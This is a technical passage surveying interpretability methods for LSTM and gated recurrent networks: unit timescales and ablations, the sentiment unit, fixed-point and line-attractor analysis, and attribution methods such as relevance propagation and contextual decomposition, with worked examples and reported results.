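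They defined a unit's timescale as the number of words it took for the difference in its activation to halve. This measure includes information the network rewrites through its hidden state, which a timescale computed from forget gates leaves out. Of the 635 second-layer units they could measure, about 70 per cent had timescales below 3 words and about 13 per cent above 7. The values were similar on Wikipedia text (correlation 0.82) and at an arbitrary point in the sentence (correlation 0.83).

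Most units had about the same timescale when the words of the earlier context were shuffled as when the context was replaced. Most of what these units retained therefore depended on which words had occurred. A small set of units, including almost all those with long timescales, retained more when the context was a coherent sequence.

Unit 1150 had a timescale of about 7 words, which put it 64th. The two number units had timescales of only about 3 words and ranked around 129th, although they carry number over long distances. This is probably because a new clause soon brings a new subject, and the units then reset. If so, their measured timescale reflects how soon the next subject arrives and is a poor measure of how long they could hold a value. A search for long memories that started at the top of this ranking would have reached more than 100 other units before these two.

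### Why long memory and importance come apart

Chien and colleagues then removed two groups of units with longer timescales. Nine "controller" units had many strong connections to one another and to the gates of other units. Ten "integrator" units had the longest timescales in the network and more ordinary connections. For each group, they measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell, and compared this with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the layer.

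| Units removed | Harm over all words, compared with random units | Harm at the last word of a sentence, compared with random units |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | much greater (d = 4.85) | smaller (d = 0.67) |
| Integrators | smaller (d = 2.50) | slightly greater (d = 0.34) |

Here d is the difference in harm divided by its standard deviation across 100 batches of text, so it reflects the consistency of the difference more than its size. Over all words, the units with the longest memories mattered less than units picked at random. They mattered more only at the ends of sentences, and that result is weak because its p-value of 0.017 comes from one of four comparisons. Chien and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

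Part of the explanation is that the harm is averaged over all words. If removing one unit lowers the probability of the right word by 0.2, but only at one word in 100, the average drop is 0.002. If removing another lowers it by 0.01 at every word, the average drop is five times as large. Most words depend mainly on the few words before them, and most randomly chosen units have short timescales, so removing one is likely to do a little harm at many words. Averaging also hides the effect of removing unit 988, which severely harmed agreement when a singular subject was followed by plural nouns but hardly changed the result of the mixed test.

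A unit's importance also depends on the weights applied to its output, which its timescale does not reflect. The controllers had moderate to long timescales and a large effect over all words, perhaps because they affect the gates of many other units.

It is uncertain how far this generalises. In the main network, the few units with long timescales had more strong connections than the rest. A GRU and a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer also had few such units, but those units did not have more strong connections than the others.

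### The sentiment unit

The best-known single cell in an LSTM tracks whether a review is favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. In this variant, the current input also multiplies the previous hidden state. They then used the final cell states as inputs to a simple classifier that labelled reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that one unit had much more weight than the others.

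A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network produced positive reviews when the unit was fixed at 1 and negative reviews when it was fixed at -1. The negative samples sometimes included favourable sentences, which they attributed to the training data having over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed random samples but gave no success rate. Even so, the intervention shows that the unit influences the text the network generates.

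Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked the claim that the information was nearly all in one place. They trained classifiers with and without the unit on four sets of reviews, which produced these accuracies:

| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
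| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford set, each using 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit scored high on IMDB by itself and is an unusually compact summary of sentiment, but many other units also carry the same information.

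This deletion removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but left it in the running LSTM. Each new classifier could also learn to rely on other units. The results therefore don't show whether the language model would predict worse without the unit, and they don't contradict the generation experiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how well the final state summarised a whole review, and found that it could depend heavily on the last word. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review cut accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, about what a classifier would get by labelling every review positive. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one added word but not with ten. Averaging the cell states over the whole review made the classifier far more robust, with 89.13 per cent accuracy when "Wonderful" was added, although it was less accurate on the unaltered short reviews.

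### Redundancy, and what to put in place of a cell

When two cells do the same job, like the pairs that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described, each can hide the effect of removing the other. If two cells each add 3 to the score for "yes", the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.998. Removing either cell lowers the probability to 0.95 but leaves the answer the same, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. An ablation that doesn't change the answer is therefore poor evidence that a cell is unused. Units 776 and 988 were easy to find because the network had no other copy of the subject's grammatical number that lasted past a second noun.

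Later studies of other networks found the same problem. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single readable units from a language model hardly changed its predictions, but removing the feature they represented from all units at once harmed the predictions far more than removing a random direction did. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that in recurrent networks trained on decision tasks, removing any one direction that encoded a task variable changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent.

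The opposite error is also possible, because setting a cell to zero does more than remove information. Zero is itself a value, and what it means depends on the cell. Consider a cell that always outputs 0.76 and acts only as a constant offset, and a quotation switch that outputs 0.76 inside quotation marks and 0 outside:

| Replacement value | Constant cell | Quotation switch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the offset and may do harm, though the cell stored nothing | Has the same effect as "outside" |
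| The cell's average | Changes nothing | Gives a value between the two that the network never encounters |
| The cell's value from another text | Changes nothing | Gives "inside" or "outside", depending on the text |

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects zeroing a neuron because that can cause failures unrelated to what the neuron does. It instead swaps in the value the neuron takes on an alternative input. Swapping also allows a more specific prediction, because if the cell carries the information, the output should change to the answer that fits the other input rather than just get worse.

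Combining values that each occur normally can still produce a state that the network does not normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a simple case in which a network's normal states fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the circle, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. The same can happen for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The new state does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use, because the output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

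The number units are a likely example. Each one tends to shut off the other, so both are rarely active at once. Copying unit 988's value from a singular sentence into a plural one would leave both active. Copying both units' values would be a fairer test.

### Causal tests on gated networks since 2025

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a gentler way to remove a memory. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its network has three LSTM layers, each with 32 channels, which are grids of values matching the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had used probes to read planned moves from the cell state of a similar agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read 59 of the 96 channels directly, because a high value on a square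 meant that a box or the agent would later move from it in a particular direction.

To test these channels, the researchers set each one's previous value to zero at every step and let the network recompute it from the current view of the board. The channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer store a plan. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

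Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits based on earlier probes worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for the box and 20.7 per cent for the agent. The researchers say the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

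The forget gate mattered little in this agent. Fixing it at its average reduced the solve rate by 2.66 per cent, and fixing the old cell state at its average at the start of each move reduced it by 21.28 per cent. When the researchers fixed the candidate, the input gate, the output gate or the hidden state at its average, the agent solved nothing. Most of the agent's memory passes through the hidden state. Its output gate ranges from -1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so it can carry more information than a standard output gate, and the result may not transfer to ordinary LSTMs.

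In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) added an LSTM-style cell to a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly. The network had to compute successive rows of a chaotic pattern of zeros and ones, then reproduce an earlier row. Setting the cell to zero just before this last step cut the share of rows recalled perfectly from 86.3 to 58.6 per cent when training covered up to 12 steps, and from 67.6 to 38.7 per cent when it covered up to 20. In a control test that required only the current row, which needs no memory, the network still got 99 per cent of the digits right.

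They also swapped cells between two unrelated inputs. When one trained network was then asked for the row from two steps back, it returned the other input's row, with every digit correct, for 99.6 per cent of test inputs. For some other delays the swap made almost no difference, so the network must have stored those rows outside the cell. Different trained networks stored different rows in the cell.

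Another experiment shows that an ablation can easily suggest a memory that isn't there. In networks trained only to compute the pattern forwards, Kavuncu and Hafez blocked the cell's output for one step but left its contents intact. By step 60, no row was entirely correct in any of the 15 networks, which included two simpler designs. The networks used the cell's output to calculate every step, and losing it once was enough to disrupt the pattern.

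## Analysing the whole state when no single cell holds the memory

Some memories are spread over many cells, like the short-range code for grammatical number that Lakretz and colleagues found. Researchers can study such memories by treating all the values in the state as the coordinates of a single point, instead of testing individual cells. Each input moves the point, and the network's recurrence then moves it further. If the point stops moving once the input has passed, its position can serve as a memory. For an LSTM, the coordinates have to include both the cell state and the hidden state, because the next step depends on both.

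### A memory that two cells hold together

Suppose two cells hold the values a and b. Both have a forget gate of 0.6, and both receive feedback through the hidden state that depends on the sum of the two values:

```
a_new = 0.6 a + 0.3 (a + b)
b_new = 0.6 b + 0.1 (a + b)
```

A real LSTM would pass this feedback through tanh functions, which are nearly linear for small values, and the example treats them as exactly linear. Adding the two equations gives a_new + b_new = a + b, so the sum never changes, although each forget gate erases 40 per cent of its cell's contents at every step.

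Suppose the network has stored a total of 1, and irrelevant inputs then add some amount to a and subtract the same amount from b.

| Step | Irrelevant input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | 1.75 | -0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1.35 | -0.35 | 1 |
| 3 | -2 | -0.89 | 1.89 | 1 |
| 4 | none | -0.23 | 1.23 | 1 |

The stored total can't be read from either cell alone. With a stored total of -1, a would hold -0.75 and b would hold -0.25 at rest. But a is close to -0.75 at step 3, and b is close to -0.25 at step 2, even though the stored total is still 1 at both steps.

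Without input, the point stays still wherever a = 3b, for example at (0.75, 0.25) or (-1.5, -0.5). These positions, called fixed points, form a line. The point returns to this line after a push to the side, so researchers call the line a line attractor. The point's position along the line records the total.

The Jacobian describes how the state moves near a fixed point. It is a table of how much a small change in each number alters each number at the next step. In this example its rows are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.7). An eigenvector is a direction that the table only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here the direction (3, 1) has an eigenvalue of 1, and (1, -1) has an eigenvalue of 0.6. An eigenvalue λ works like a forget gate for a whole direction, with a timescale of -1/ln|λ|. Differences between the cells therefore fade with a timescale of about two steps, while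 their total lasts indefinitely, which the forget gates alone would again not show.

Reading the memory also requires the left eigenvector, which is (1, 1) here. Its entries give the weight of each cell's input in the total. Adding 1 to either a or b raises the total by 1, and after a few steps the cells hold the same values in both cases.

### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Nobody can solve the equations of a large trained network by hand, so researchers search for its fixed points numerically. Letting the network run without input finds only the points that attract the state. It misses saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed minimising a measure of speed instead. For a network that updates in steps, the measure is

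```
q(h) = (1/N) * |h - F(h, 0)|²
```

where h is the state, N is the number of values in it and F(h, 0) is the state one step later with an input of zero. The search adjusts h, leaves the weights alone, and repeats from many states that the network visits in normal use. It also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. A linear description can still be accurate there if the state hardly moves in the time the task takes.

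Sussillo and Barak's clearest test was a network of 1,000 units, without gates, that had to maintain three independent switches. Each switch took the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three switches, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. As they raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the next memory. The saddles therefore mark how strong an input must be to change what the network remembers.

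Fixed points depend on the input. Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input, and each fixed point existed only while its input was present. Studies of text usually set the input to zero, which never happens with real text.

### A running total of sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated network and plain recurrent networks on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

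They first ran the trained LSTM on 1,000 test reviews and applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden state, while the states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews were spread over many more. After training, positive words moved the state one way, negative words the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

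The search then found about 500 points with q below 10^-8. At that threshold, a typical number in the state changes by less than 0.0001 per step, so even a steady drift would add up to less than 0.02 over 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. The points lay along a nearly straight curve that pointed in almost the same direction as the output weights. The state could stay nearly unchanged at almost any position along this curve, which is more informative than the alignment. Some alignment is expected because the prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden values, so anything that affects it has to appear along those weights.

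At each fixed point, the slowest direction had a timescale of about 1,000 words and the next two had timescales of about 100. Over 175 words, the slowest keeps 84 per cent of a change, the next two each keep 17 per cent, and the others keep less. Positive and negative words had values of opposite sign along the slowest direction's left eigenvector, and neutral words had values near zero. The LSTM was therefore mostly adding up positive and negative words.

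The linear description was accurate for single steps. Starting from the LSTM's actual state, the linear model at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent of the state's size. However, most words barely move the state, so a model that predicts no movement could also have a low error, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not report that error for comparison. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM, so the poor result came from errors in the approximation, not from a limit on what linear models can do.

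The accuracies also show how little the task requires. A bag-of-words model adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order.

| Reviews | Bag of words | Plain recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37% | 92.96% | 95.84% | 95.05% |
| IMDB | 88.53% | 87.08% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.74% | 78.09% | 80.25% | 80.09% |

A running total is nearly the best available solution on all three, so training unsurprisingly found one. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) extends the result to more categories. With N unordered categories, the fixed points fill a shape with N - 1 dimensions, such as a line for two categories or a triangle for three. But according to the same paper, adding up evidence can't solve language modelling or translation.

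### What the running total leaves out

A running total can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this problem in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, mainly using a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review cut the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model, so a small part of the computation depended on word order.

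They looked for words that changed the network's response to whatever came next. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started the network on the line, fed it the word and measured how much its sensitivity to further inputs changed. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects. So did "zero", probably because of phrases such as "zero stars".

These words push the state off the line, which changes the next word's effect on the total. After "not", positive words count for less and negative words become more favourable. The state returns to the line within about 5 to 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in these sideways movements, with average timescales of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the sideways component at every step, the network stopped handling context correctly but still added up positive and negative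 words. This is like ablating a cell, but it removes a direction through the state instead.

None of this appeared in the plot of the two main components, because the sideways movements lie almost entirely outside them. Components that explain 90 per cent of the variance may therefore explain less than 90 per cent of the computation, since a small movement can reverse the meaning of the next word.

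To check their account, they added the same effects to a bag-of-words model. In the extended model, 400 modifier words briefly changed the weights of later words, and the beginning and end of each review received extra emphasis, as in the GRU. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU. On IMDB, where the best network in this study was an LSTM with 91.59 per cent accuracy, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.47 to 90.75 per cent. This closed only 60 per cent of the gap, so the account is less complete for that LSTM.

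### Which gates create slow directions

A line attractor needs an eigenvalue very close to 1, which usually takes precise tuning of the weights in a network without gates. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) calculated how gates change this in very large, untrained networks with random weights.

In the LSTM, the forget gate creates the slow directions. As the random weights feeding the forget gates grow, the gates behave more like switches, and more eigenvalues gather near 1. In the extreme case, with no biases, half the forget gates are fully open, and the number of directions with an eigenvalue of 1 is half the number of cells. The GRU's update gate has the same effect. But the calculation describes one step at a time, and a slow direction may not stay slow if a different set of gates opens at the next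 step.

The input and output gates mainly control the size of the largest eigenvalue, which grows roughly with the square root of the strength of the weights feeding either gate. The forget gate affects it less. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, small changes grow, and the network's behaviour can become more complicated or even chaotic. In the GRU, the reset gate mainly controls this eigenvalue, and it also controls the number of fixed points. Can and colleagues could map the fixed points only for the GRU, because the LSTM's cell state does not follow the bell-shaped distribution that their method requires.

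One of their results gives a simple rule for starting values. An untrained LSTM at rest with all its states at zero returns there after a small push only if

```
σ(b_f) + σ(b_i) * σ(b_o) * a_h < 1
```

Here the candidate's recurrent weights have standard deviation a_h/√N for N cells. With all biases at zero, a_h must be below 2 for small activity to die out. Raising only the forget bias to 3 lowers this limit to 0.19, so even weak feedback makes small activity grow. Chrono initialisation avoids this by giving the input and forget gates opposite biases, which makes the input gate equal to 1 - f. Both sides of the condition then shrink together as the timescale grows, and the limit stays at 2 if all the cells share the same biases.

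The GRU's update gate also controls how fast a unit approaches its resting value without changing that value, while the LSTM's forget gate affects both. A GRU unit is at rest when h = z*h + (1 - z)*g, which simplifies to h = g for any update gate value z below 1. An LSTM cell is at rest when c = i*g/(1 - f), so its resting value depends on the forget gate value f.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, followed the state over longer periods in a related model with an update gate and an output gate. When the update gates were nearly switches, the network could add up inputs along its slow directions over a wide range of weight strengths, without fine-tuning. It kept the result long after the input ended, but not forever, because the state was slightly unstable. Without a gate, a slow direction that is hard to disturb is equally hard to clear,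 but in this model, briefly closing the output gates erased the stored result.

This theory explains why gated networks might find line attractors easily, but not why the plain recurrent networks in the sentiment study found them too. Gates are evidently not necessary for this task. Trained LSTMs may also need only a few slow directions, since most LSTM units in Livi's experiments had timescales near 2 steps and a small number had much longer ones.

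### When there is no smooth line

Some gated networks store a continuous quantity in separate stable states instead of along a continuous line. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and GRUs to keep track of an angle from a signal of its rotation speed. An ideal solution would be a ring of fixed points, one for every angle. The networks mostly formed stable points alternating with saddles, so a stored angle would tend to drift to the nearest stable point. Neither the LSTMs nor the GRUs learned a second task, which was to hold an angle through a delay with no input. Gu and colleagues were comparing these networks with their own design, and better-tuned LSTMs might have done better.

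Separate stops do less harm in sentiment classification, where the output only has to be on the correct side of zero. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) explains in theory why imperfect lines and rings can still work. If a small change to the weights breaks up an ideal ring of fixed points, a nearby ring still attracts the state, which moves slowly along it, so the memory drifts instead of vanishing.

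A network can also solve the same task without its state coming to rest. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained on a task that normally produces two line attractors, with a penalty for resembling an earlier solution. These networks solved the task with oscillations, and their activity no longer followed the slow points. The task alone therefore doesn't guarantee a line attractor, and each network has to be checked for one.

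Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found that fixed points explain very little about the plain recurrent networks they trained to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing each output symbol, so one might expect the networks to have a separate attractor for each hidden state. The networks had no gates and received only random noise as input.

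Without noise, the state always fell to a single fixed point, but with noise it circled on a closed path. It lingered in slow regions, each favouring a different output, and moved quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point explained little of this motion, so the researchers ran the network many times from different positions and measured how long the favoured output took to change. Between each slow region and the fast route out of it, they found a "kick-zone" where small amounts of noise determined whether the state would leave.

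Torre and colleagues then examined individual units. In the network trained on a two-state process, six of the 150 units started the transitions, three for each direction. Silencing them trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next region. The paper says a "gate" opens at each transition, meaning that a unit's total input rises above zero. An LSTM gate is instead a learned multiplier. The study combined the two approaches by using the map of the whole state to identify when those six units mattered.

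### Did the gates help the analyst?

The analysis of the sentiment networks made almost no use of the gates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues treated each network's update as a single function F and had software calculate the derivatives, so the same procedure worked on networks with three gates, fewer, or none. This is useful for studying what a kind of network computes. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that the arrangement of fixed points varied much less between designs than the patterns of activity did. Two networks may therefore be computing the same thing even if plots of their cells' activity look quite different.

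Gates affected what the networks could do. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's comparison, all the gated networks responded differently to "awesome" when it came after "not". The plain network's response hardly changed, and shuffling the words didn't hurt its performance. But the researchers found the mechanism by measuring sensitivity to inputs, without looking at gate values. Together, the gate values may still have contained the information, as they did for Foo and Chang's probe.

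Analysing the whole state requires controls, just as plotting gates does. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines an image classifier that updates its state repeatedly while processing one image. Each step had one fixed point, which attracted the state from any starting position. The untrained classifier also had attracting fixed points, so the attraction came from the architecture and was not evidence of what the network had learned.

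The method also does not directly show how the LSTM's parts produce a slow direction, but the gates can help explain this. In the two-cell example, an eigenvalue of 1 alongside forget gates of 0.6 means that feedback through the hidden state maintains the memory. If the forget gates had been near 1, the cells could have held most of the memory by themselves. After finding a slow direction in a trained LSTM, an analyst can make the same comparison by recording the forget gates of the cells that contribute most to that direction.

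## Tracing an output back to earlier inputs

A slow direction in the state can show that a network keeps information for a hundred words, but not which of those words led to a particular prediction. Attribution methods divide the credit for one output among the inputs that came before it. Gates make this division difficult because they multiply values that each depend on those inputs.

### Why a product has no obvious split

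If an output is 0.3 + 0.1, the two terms contribute 0.3 and 0.1. Credit is harder to divide when a forget gate of 0.5 multiplies a stored value of 0.8 to give 0.4. Setting either one to 0 removes the whole 0.4, so either could be credited with all of it. If one input set the value and another set the gate, this choice affects which input the output is traced back to.

In a small example, each item the cell reads has two numbers, a and b, and the network's output is the final cell state.

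```
i_t = 1
f_t = σ(2 - 4 b_t)
g_t = tanh(1.1 a_t)

item 1, a signal (a = 1, b = 0):   c_1 = tanh(1.1)          = 0.80
item 2, a reset  (a = 0, b = 1):   c_2 = σ(-2) * 0.80

= 0.119 * 0.80       = 0.095
```

Without the reset, the forget gate would have been σ(2), or 0.881, and the output would have been 0.705. The reset therefore lowered the output by 0.61, entirely through the forget gate.

### Gradients and occlusion

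The gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. For the small cell, the chain rule gives

```
signal:  f_2 * (1 - c_1²) * 1.1         =  0.047
reset:   c_1 * f_2 * (1 - f_2) * (-4)   = -0.336
```

Madsen used the size of this gradient to colour earlier characters. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which changes nothing for the two inputs above because both are 1. The methods differ when an input is 0, as a is at the second step. Increasing a slightly there would raise the output by 1.1 times as much, so the plain gradient scores it higher than any input that was present, while the variant scores it 0.

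A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the reset had a weight of -20 instead of -4, it would erase the signal completely, and removing the reset would change the output by 0.705. But the gradient for the reset would be less than a millionth, because the gate would be on the flat part of the sigmoid.

Occlusion avoids this problem by setting one input to zero, running the network again and recording the change in the output. It assigns 0.095 to the signal and -0.61 to the reset. These values don't add up to the output, and a sequence of 100 items needs 100 extra runs.

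### Relevance propagation: all the credit to the value

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's value and passes it backwards as "relevance". At each sum, every term receives a share in proportion to its value. In the first cell worked out by hand, which kept 1.8 and wrote -0.2 to reach 1.6, a relevance of 1.6 would split into 1.8 and -0.2. Because the shares are divided by the sum, they become very large when the terms nearly cancel. The usual rule therefore adds a small number to the denominator, which loses a little relevance.

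Gates multiply values, so they need a rule beyond the one for sums. In 2017, Leila Arras and three co-authors proposed giving all of a product's relevance to the value and none to the gate, because they argued that gates control the flow of information but aren't information themselves. In the small cell, the output's relevance of 0.095 passes to the stored value, then to the first candidate and then to the signal, while the reset gets 0.

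Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) justified this rule mathematically in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They modelled a product's relevance as σ(z_g) * tanh(z_s) times a constant, where z_g and z_s are the inputs to the gate and the candidate. Because a sigmoid never reaches zero, the nearest point where this relevance is zero has z_s = 0 and z_g unchanged. In a first-order expansion around that point, the gate's term contains tanh(0) and vanishes. The justification therefore depends on comparing the actual state with one in which the value is missing but the gate is already set. Explaining why the gate had that setting requires a different comparison.

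In a full LSTM, the relevance of a candidate also passes to the previous hidden state. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) explains that the old cell state therefore receives relevance both directly and through the hidden state. The method can follow information that the network has rewritten, which a product of forget gates would not capture.

### Contextual decomposition: a phrase and the rest

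In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) present contextual decomposition, a method that runs forwards through the sequence and splits every cell state and hidden state into two parts. One part is due only to a chosen phrase, and the other involves anything else.

First, the method writes each gate and candidate as a sum of contributions from the current input, the two parts of the previous hidden state and the bias. Because the sigmoid and tanh aren't additive, it adds the sources one at a time, records how much each changes the result and averages over the possible orders. The bias always goes first because Murdoch and colleagues found that this worked better. In the small cell, the second forget gate splits into 0.881 from the bias and -0.762 from the reset.

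Next, it multiplies out the products in the cell-state equation. A term belongs to the phrase only if at least one factor comes from the phrase and any others come from the phrase or a bias. With the signal as the phrase, the second step gives

```
phrase:  0.881 * 0.80   =  0.705
rest:   -0.762 * 0.80   = -0.610
```

Finally, it splits the tanh of the cell state in the same way and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate, a step the small cell does not have.

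The score is 0 when the phrase contains only the reset and 0.095 when it contains both items. Subtracting the two separate scores from the joint score gives an interaction of -0.61, which measures the reset's effect on the signal.

| Method | Signal | Reset | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.047 | -0.336 | not calculated |
| Occlusion | 0.095 | -0.610 | not calculated |
| Relevance propagation | 0.095 | 0 | not calculated |
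| Contextual decomposition | 0.705 | 0 | -0.610 |

All four rows describe the same cell on the same input. In a larger network, contextual decomposition is less exact than it appears here. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the method can only approximate a word's effect, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error.

### Tests with a known right answer

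Nobody knows the correct attribution for ordinary text, so a strange result may come from the attribution method or from the network. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* by using arithmetic tasks. Each sequence contained up to 14 numbers, two of them in a separate input channel, and an LSTM with a single cell had to add those two or subtract the second from the first. The credit for each of these two numbers should then rise or fall in step with the number itself, and the other positions should get none. They trained 50 networks per task, all of them almost perfectly accurate.

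On addition, four methods had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers: gradient times input, occlusion, contextual decomposition, and relevance propagation that gives no credit to gates. Subtraction was harder because the network has to use its gates to tell the first number from the second.

| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
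|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | -1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | -0.988 | 98.3% |
| Relevance, none to gates | 0.985 | -0.993 | 99.3% |
| Relevance, half to gates | 0.077 | -0.289 | 42.3% |
| Relevance, split in proportion | 0.031 | -0.084 | 15.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | -0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | -0.259 | -0.500 | 49.4% |

Arras and her co-authors suggest that occlusion fails because the network was never trained on a sequence with one of the two numbers missing. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because of saturated gates, which are hard to split accurately into a sum.

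Failing this test on a one-cell network is a serious flaw in a method, but passing it proves less. Arras and colleagues left out separate marker symbols because it is unclear how much credit a marker deserves. But markers are typical of inputs that work through a gate, so leaving them out favours a rule that gives gates no credit. The good result also weakened when the LSTM had more cells, which the researchers took as a sign that the gates might be storing the numbers too.

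Giving gates no relevance can hide an input that matters, as a small game shows. An agent collects coins, which earn a reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the final reward. The network stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. When gates received no relevance, the moneybag got no credit, although every coin's value depended on it. Splitting relevance between gate and value, equally or in proportion, gave the moneybag credit. These splitting rules had done badly on subtraction, so neither splitting relevance nor withholding it from gates is right for every network.

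### Tests on real text

Arras and colleagues used a trained LSTM that sorted film review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each sentence and measured the change in accuracy. If a method has found the words that support a correct answer, removing its top-ranked words should lower accuracy a lot. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scores 100, relevance propagation that gave no credit to gates scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66 and the plain gradient 35. The version of relevance propagation that gave half the credit to gates scored -3.

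They also took sentences the network had got wrong and removed the words that most opposed the right answer. Relevance propagation fell to 49 and contextual decomposition to 36. Occlusion has an advantage in both tests because it ranks words by nearly the same operation the tests perform. Relevance propagation did almost as well as occlusion in the first test with only one forward and one backward pass.

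Relevance propagation can give credit to words such as "not", even though it gave zero to the reset in the small cell. For 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, it gave the negation an average of 2.5 and the positive word an average of -1.4. In a trained network, "not" can add to the cell state as well as change the gates, and the method credits that addition.

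*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gave gates no relevance, because earlier work suggested that relevance propagation performs poorly on LSTMs when it assigns relevance to gates. The paper tested explanations of verb agreement, where the most relevant word should be the subject or another noun of the right grammatical number. Relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, did best.

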